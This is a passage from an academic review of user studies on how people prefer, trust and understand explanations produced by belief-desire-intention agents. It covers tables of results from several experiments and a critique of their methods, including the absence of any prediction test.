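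Rombach and colleagues suggest marking each part of an explanation by how reliable it is. For the misclassified contamination, the report would mark the sequence of steps as guaranteed by the system's structure and the reason for the "minor" classification as generated by the model. This would show an auditor which part of the report to doubt, though not why the model was wrong.

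## Whether people understand and trust the explanations

Marking the reliable parts of an explanation helps only if the person reading it can make use of them. The case for BDI agents assumes that people can, because they also explain one another's actions by beliefs and goals. Since 2010, researchers have tested this assumption with several hundred people. Their studies measure different things, so it helps to separate four questions about someone who hears why the go-home agent took the bus:

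- *Preference.* Do they like this explanation better than another, or find it more useful?
- *Trust.* Are they willing to rely on the agent?
- *Self-rated understanding.* Do they feel that they understand it?
- *Prediction.* Can they tell what it will do on a dry evening when no train is due?

People can trust an explanation and feel that they understand the agent when they don't. For example, someone might like the false explanation "I took the bus because it is cheaper", trust the agent and feel that they understand it, then wrongly expect it to change how it travels when fares go up.

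### Which reasons people choose

Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, showed the actions of a simulated firefighter to 20 people who were not firefighting experts. For each action, the participants chose among four explanations: the goal directly above the action in the tree, the goal above that one, the beliefs that made the action possible, or the later step that the action prepared for.

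People often chose goals and hardly ever chose the later step. But when the agent had picked one of several alternatives, they tended to prefer beliefs. This makes sense because all the alternatives serve the same goal, so the goal can't explain the choice between them.

Broekens and colleagues ran a similar test with an agent that makes pancakes, dividing 30 people into three equal groups. One group saw each action explained by the goal above it, another by the belief that enabled it, and the third by the next goal or action. Everyone rated the explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness.

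Goals did slightly better on average, but the best method depended on the action. For three actions, for example, the next step was the better explanation. Broekens and colleagues had expected the best method to depend on the type of node above the action, but the pattern was less regular. They also asked participants to compose their own explanations from the elements of the goal-plan tree. Every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal above it. This was the enabling condition for a step in a sequence, and both the enabling condition and the condition on the goal above for a choice between alternatives.

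Broekens and colleagues asked whether an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions are enough for useful explanations. Their results are encouraging, since people could build explanations they liked from what the tree contained. But participants could choose only from the tree, so they could not ask for a reason it lacked, such as why a recipe puts one step before another. The study also measured usefulness narrowly, by asking participants how useful each explanation would be for learning to make pancakes. That suits a training system, but an explanation could teach someone to cook without telling them much about the agent.

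A much larger survey supports combining goals with beliefs. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024), analysed answers from 468 people in the UK about 28 actions of a household robot. Each person saw seven actions explained by a belief, seven by a goal, seven by both, and seven by a sentence that only restated the action. For example, the belief behind preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Participants rated how useful each explanation was for understanding the action, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers added up each person's seven ratings for each type, giving a score between 7 and 49.

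| Explanation | Median score |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief only | 38 |
| Goal only | 36 |
| The action restated | 20 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between beliefs and goals. Kopecka and colleagues had predicted that the combination would do best and registered that prediction before collecting the data, so they did not pick out the pattern afterwards.

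The researchers also found that people who liked the robot more gave higher ratings to every type of explanation, even the restated action, which explains nothing. Ratings of usefulness therefore partly reflect how people feel about the robot. When the researchers subtracted each person's score for the restated actions, the effect of liking the robot disappeared, but the combined explanations still scored highest.

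### Preferences and one-factor explanations

None of these studies included valuings, the agent's stated preferences among available options. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tested them with 74 people. Participants imagined that a phone assistant called SAM had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. They read five explanations, each built from some of the following parts:

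- *Beliefs:* no bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus.
- *A valuing:* the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- *A link:* SAM had to buy the ticket so that the user could catch the bus.
- *A desire:* SAM wanted to make it possible for the user to catch the bus.

Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was, then ranked all five.

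| Parts included | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | first |
| All four parts | joint second |
| Valuing only | joint second |
| Beliefs only | joint last |
| Beliefs and desire | joint last |

Winikoff and Sidorenko used these rankings to estimate how much each part of an explanation affected people's preferences. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, while beliefs multiplied them by about 2.3 and desires by 1.7. Including a link cut the odds by more than two thirds, but only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length instead.

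The valuing probably did so well partly because of the scenario. The missing bicycle explains why SAM didn't suggest cycling, but the user could still have walked. Only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus over walking, so the two explanations without it were incomplete. The valuing also gave speed as the reason for the preference. A bare statement that SAM preferred the bus, like the valuings in Winikoff's 2026 procedure, might have been less popular.

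The results don't support making explanations as short as possible. The top-ranked explanation was longer than those with only beliefs or only a valuing, and the longest explanation tied for second. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore advise against limiting an explanation to one belief or one goal, a limit several earlier studies had used.

Survey participants also answered a question about whether they trusted SAM because it could give a relevant explanation. Their answers were moderately correlated with their general trust in technology (0.46, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The result cannot show that explanations increased trust, because every participant saw the same ones. The question also combined whether people trusted SAM with whether the explanations were the reason.

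### When people want an explanation

In all these studies, the researchers decided which actions to explain. For *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Cong Wang, Roberto Calandra and Verena Klös asked 33 students and academics when they would want an explanation from a kitchen robot. In one scenario, a user tells the robot to put some used cups in the dishwasher. The cups are on a table nearby, but the robot first goes to the dishwasher, which is further away, and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

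Each extra point on the surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The fitted model implies that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want one, compared with about 89% of those in the middle of the scale. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to have their robot explain only unexpected actions. The estimate is less certain than it looks because the 120 answers came from only 33 people, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. All the scenarios also involved actions the researchers expected people to find odd, so the results provide little evidence about routine actions.

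Participants then rated six explanations of each action for usefulness, from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

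In the dishwasher scenario, the key fact is that the door is closed, because the robot cannot open it while carrying cups. People preferred being told this fact to being given a longer list of beliefs, which suggests that selecting the right facts improves an explanation. But they rated the long list far above the goal alone, so they apparently prefer too much detail to an explanation that omits the reason.

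Goals did much worse here than in the household survey by Kopecka and colleagues, where they scored almost as well as beliefs. This is probably because the user had given the kitchen robot its task and already knew its overall goal. Explaining that it went to the dishwasher to clear the table would add nothing. The household survey used goals closer to the action, and participants had not assigned them. How useful a goal or belief is therefore seems to depend on whether the listener already knows it, which an agent cannot determine from its own data.

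### Working alongside an agent that explains itself

People can like an explanation without being able to use it. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues tested whether explanations improved people's performance. Sixteen people each worked with a software agent to find six coloured blocks in a set of virtual rooms and deliver them in a fixed order. A player could see only the blocks in their current room, and only one player could be in a room at a time. Partners who failed to coordinate would waste time searching the same rooms or fetching the same block.

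Each participant did the task twice, once with an agent that explained its actions and once with one that did not. Half the participants started with the explaining agent. Both agents reported what they saw and did, for example that they were going to room B3. The explaining agent also stated its goal, such as searching for an orange block.

| Measure | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
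| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1–7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1–7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| People who thought they got the right amount of information | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The explanations did not make the teams faster. They gave people a significantly better sense of what the agent was doing, but the small increase in how well they felt they understood its reasons was not significant. This is odd, because the explanations were reasons. People may have used "to search for an orange block" mainly as a fuller description of the action.

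Harbers and colleagues suggest several causes for the lack of improvement. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as better coordination saved. Some participants correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so they had little to learn about it. Others lost time by mixing up similar colours. The task may also have been so simple that people could guess the agent's reasons from its actions.

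The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Participants finished their second session an average of 45 seconds faster than their first, and even that difference was not significant, so explanations could have saved half a minute without the researchers detecting it.

People also seemed to be poor judges of how well the team had done. Harbers and colleagues report that in the sessions with explanations, ratings of the team's performance had a correlation of −0.55 with its actual performance. (They measured performance by completion time, where lower is better. If they used the raw times for this calculation, the negative number would mean that people judged rather well.)

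In a longer study that also measured behaviour, Frank Kaptein and colleagues (2019) gave 48 children with type 1 diabetes a health-support system to use for about three months. Children who received explanations for the tasks it suggested did those tasks less often. The researchers speculated that children might skip a task after learning that it was meant to teach something they already knew. If so, the explanations helped them understand a task's purpose and decide sensibly whether to do it, though a designer who only wanted children to do more tasks would consider this a failure.

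### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff (2026) ran the most detailed test of explanations computed from a goal-plan tree. He recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding survey volunteers, and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanation. Software generated the explanations, and a person put them into plain English.

Everyone read about two systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did, followed by the explanation, if any. Participants then answered these questions:

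1. Those who had received an explanation rated its quality, its level of detail and how well they understood the system.
2. Everyone rated their trust in the system and answered yes, no or unsure to whether it had done what it should.
3. After the third scenario for each system, everyone completed a longer questionnaire about trust, scored from 1 to 5.
4. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios side by side and chose which they preferred.

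Winikoff removed 30 of the 161 responses because the participants had failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because the participants' short and long answers about trust disagreed too much. That left 104 people, or about 35 in each group. Removing inconsistent answers reduces noise, but it also made the sample depend partly on how people answered questions about trust, one of the study's main outcomes.

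People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones did.

| System | Median trust, contrastive | Median trust, full | Median trust, none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(One passage of the paper gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round, but both are lower than either median for no explanation.)

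The differences between contrastive and full explanations were statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. The study therefore does not show that contrastive explanations increase trust. They may only have avoided some loss of trust that full explanations caused. Winikoff concludes at one point that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but the trust scores alone are too close to establish this.

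The evidence of harm comes from answers to the question of whether the system had done what it should. The next table compares these answers with people's preferences, counting each separate fact or goal in an explanation as one reason.

| What the system did | Reasons in the full / contrastive explanation | Which one people preferred | Confidence that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 / 1 | contrastive | higher with contrastive than full |
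| Mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 / 1 | contrastive | higher with contrastive than full |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 / 1 | full | lower with full than none |
| Flew towards a charging station | 4 / 1 | full | lower with full than none |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | 7 / 3 | no clear preference | no significant difference |
| Flew towards the supply depot | 7 / 2 | opinions split | no significant difference |

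In the spatula and charging scenarios, people preferred the full explanation, but those who received it were less confident in the system than those who received no explanation. An engineer who chose explanations by asking people which they preferred would therefore have picked the one associated with lower confidence.

The preference is easy to understand, because the short answers left out the facts people most needed, which were that the pancake was ready to turn and that the drone's battery was low.

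The drop in confidence is harder to explain. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust, and Davies and Esfandiari take the result as a warning against wordy explanations. But length doesn't fit the pattern very well, because the two full explanations that went with lower confidence had four reasons each, while the two with seven reasons made no significant difference to confidence.

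The drone's lower trust score with full explanations may partly reflect odd statements in them, which may have mattered more than the number of statements. When the drone flew off to charge just after accepting a request to guide a rescuer, its full explanation included that it had received no new requests. A reader could easily find this confusing, or wonder whether the drone had forgotten the rescuer. In the two delivery scenarios, the full explanation included that the drone had a task to *guide* the rescuer, although its job was to bring supplies. The contrastive versions left this out.

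The comparison with no explanation is also limited because the scenario descriptions already contained most of the reasons. Everyone read that the robot had no mixer before they read that it mixed by hand, so the explanation "I did this because I do not have a mixer" gave them no new information. Everyone also knew that the drone's battery was low. People who meet a real robot usually get no such briefing. The study therefore shows that explanations may not help people who already know the relevant facts, which fits Kaptein's speculation about the children, but it provides much less evidence about people who are puzzled.

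Some of the results could also be due to chance. If explanations had no effect, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. A strict correction for six scenarios would lower the threshold to about 0.008. The higher confidence with a contrastive explanation in the cupboard scenario meets that threshold (p = 0.005), but the two comparisons against no explanation do not (p = 0.010 and 0.012), although Winikoff had already corrected them for comparing three groups. Those two results should be replicated before anyone concludes that full explanations are harmful.

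Contrastive explanations did not score higher for quality or for having the right level of detail in any scenario. People felt they understood the system better with a contrastive explanation only when the system mixed the ingredients by hand, and that result does not meet the stricter threshold either (p = 0.041).

In *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, an earlier study of drone explanations, Mualla and colleagues (2022) combined contrastive explanations with a filter that adapted to the situation. Participants found this combination easier to understand than ordinary explanations with a fixed filter, but it had no significant effect on trust. Understanding and trust need to be measured separately, because contrastive explanations improved trust but hardly affected understanding in one study and did the reverse in the other.

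### What nobody tested

These studies measured preference far more often than anything else, and none of them tested whether people could predict the agent.

| Study | People | Preference or usefulness | Trust | Self-rated understanding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues, firefighting | 20 | yes | no | no | no |
| Broekens and colleagues, pancakes | 30 | yes | no | no | no |
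| Harbers and colleagues, teamwork | 16 | amount of information only | no | yes | no |
| Winikoff and Sidorenko, bus ticket | 74 | yes | one question | whether the explanation was clear | no |
| Kopecka and colleagues, household robot | 468 | yes | no | no | no |
| *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* | 33 | yes | no | no | no |
| Winikoff, full and contrastive | 104 | yes | yes | one question | no |

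People's feeling that they understand an agent is weak evidence that they do. Winikoff took his question about understanding from a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. People answer it by rating their own understanding, which is one such subjective measure.

A prediction test would be fairly easy to run. After participants read why the drone flew to the charging station, researchers could ask what it would do if the same request arrived when its battery was full. Full explanations might do better on this test than they did on trust. Participants could infer an answer from "My battery is low" but not from "I was not at the charging station." Researchers would have to leave the battery out of the scenario description, or everyone could work out the answer from that alone.

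*Towards Accountability* (Omeiza et al., 2021), a study of self-driving cars, comes closer to testing what people can do with an explanation. It found that contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. But people given contrastive explanations were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss, which matters more to an accident investigator than liking the explanation.

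Higher trust is also good only if the agent deserves it. Winikoff describes the systems in his study as trustworthy, and their actions were all reasonable, so more trust counted as a better result. An explanation that made people trust any system, even a faulty one, would have scored just as well. To test whether explanations produce appropriate trust, researchers would have to include an agent that sometimes acts badly, such as the one that turns every traffic signal green, and check whether its explanations make people trust it less.

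None of these studies deliberately compared a faithful explanation with a plausible but false one, although faithfulness is the main advantage claimed for BDI agents. If people trusted a made-up reason about bus fares as much as the true one, user ratings would not show whether an agent's explanations were faithful. Faithfulness would still matter to an engineer looking for a fault.

The agents were also small. The pancake agent's tree would fit on a single page, and the team task involved only six blocks. The longest explanation in Winikoff's study had seven reasons, while a full account of one choice at the parcel depot could have about 2,000. People clearly won't read 2,000 reasons, but it is less clear whether they would notice if a ten-reason summary left out the one that mattered. Participants in these studies could see the whole situation in a few sentences and spot a missing reason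 for themselves, as they seem to have done with the pancake, but someone supervising a large depot could not.
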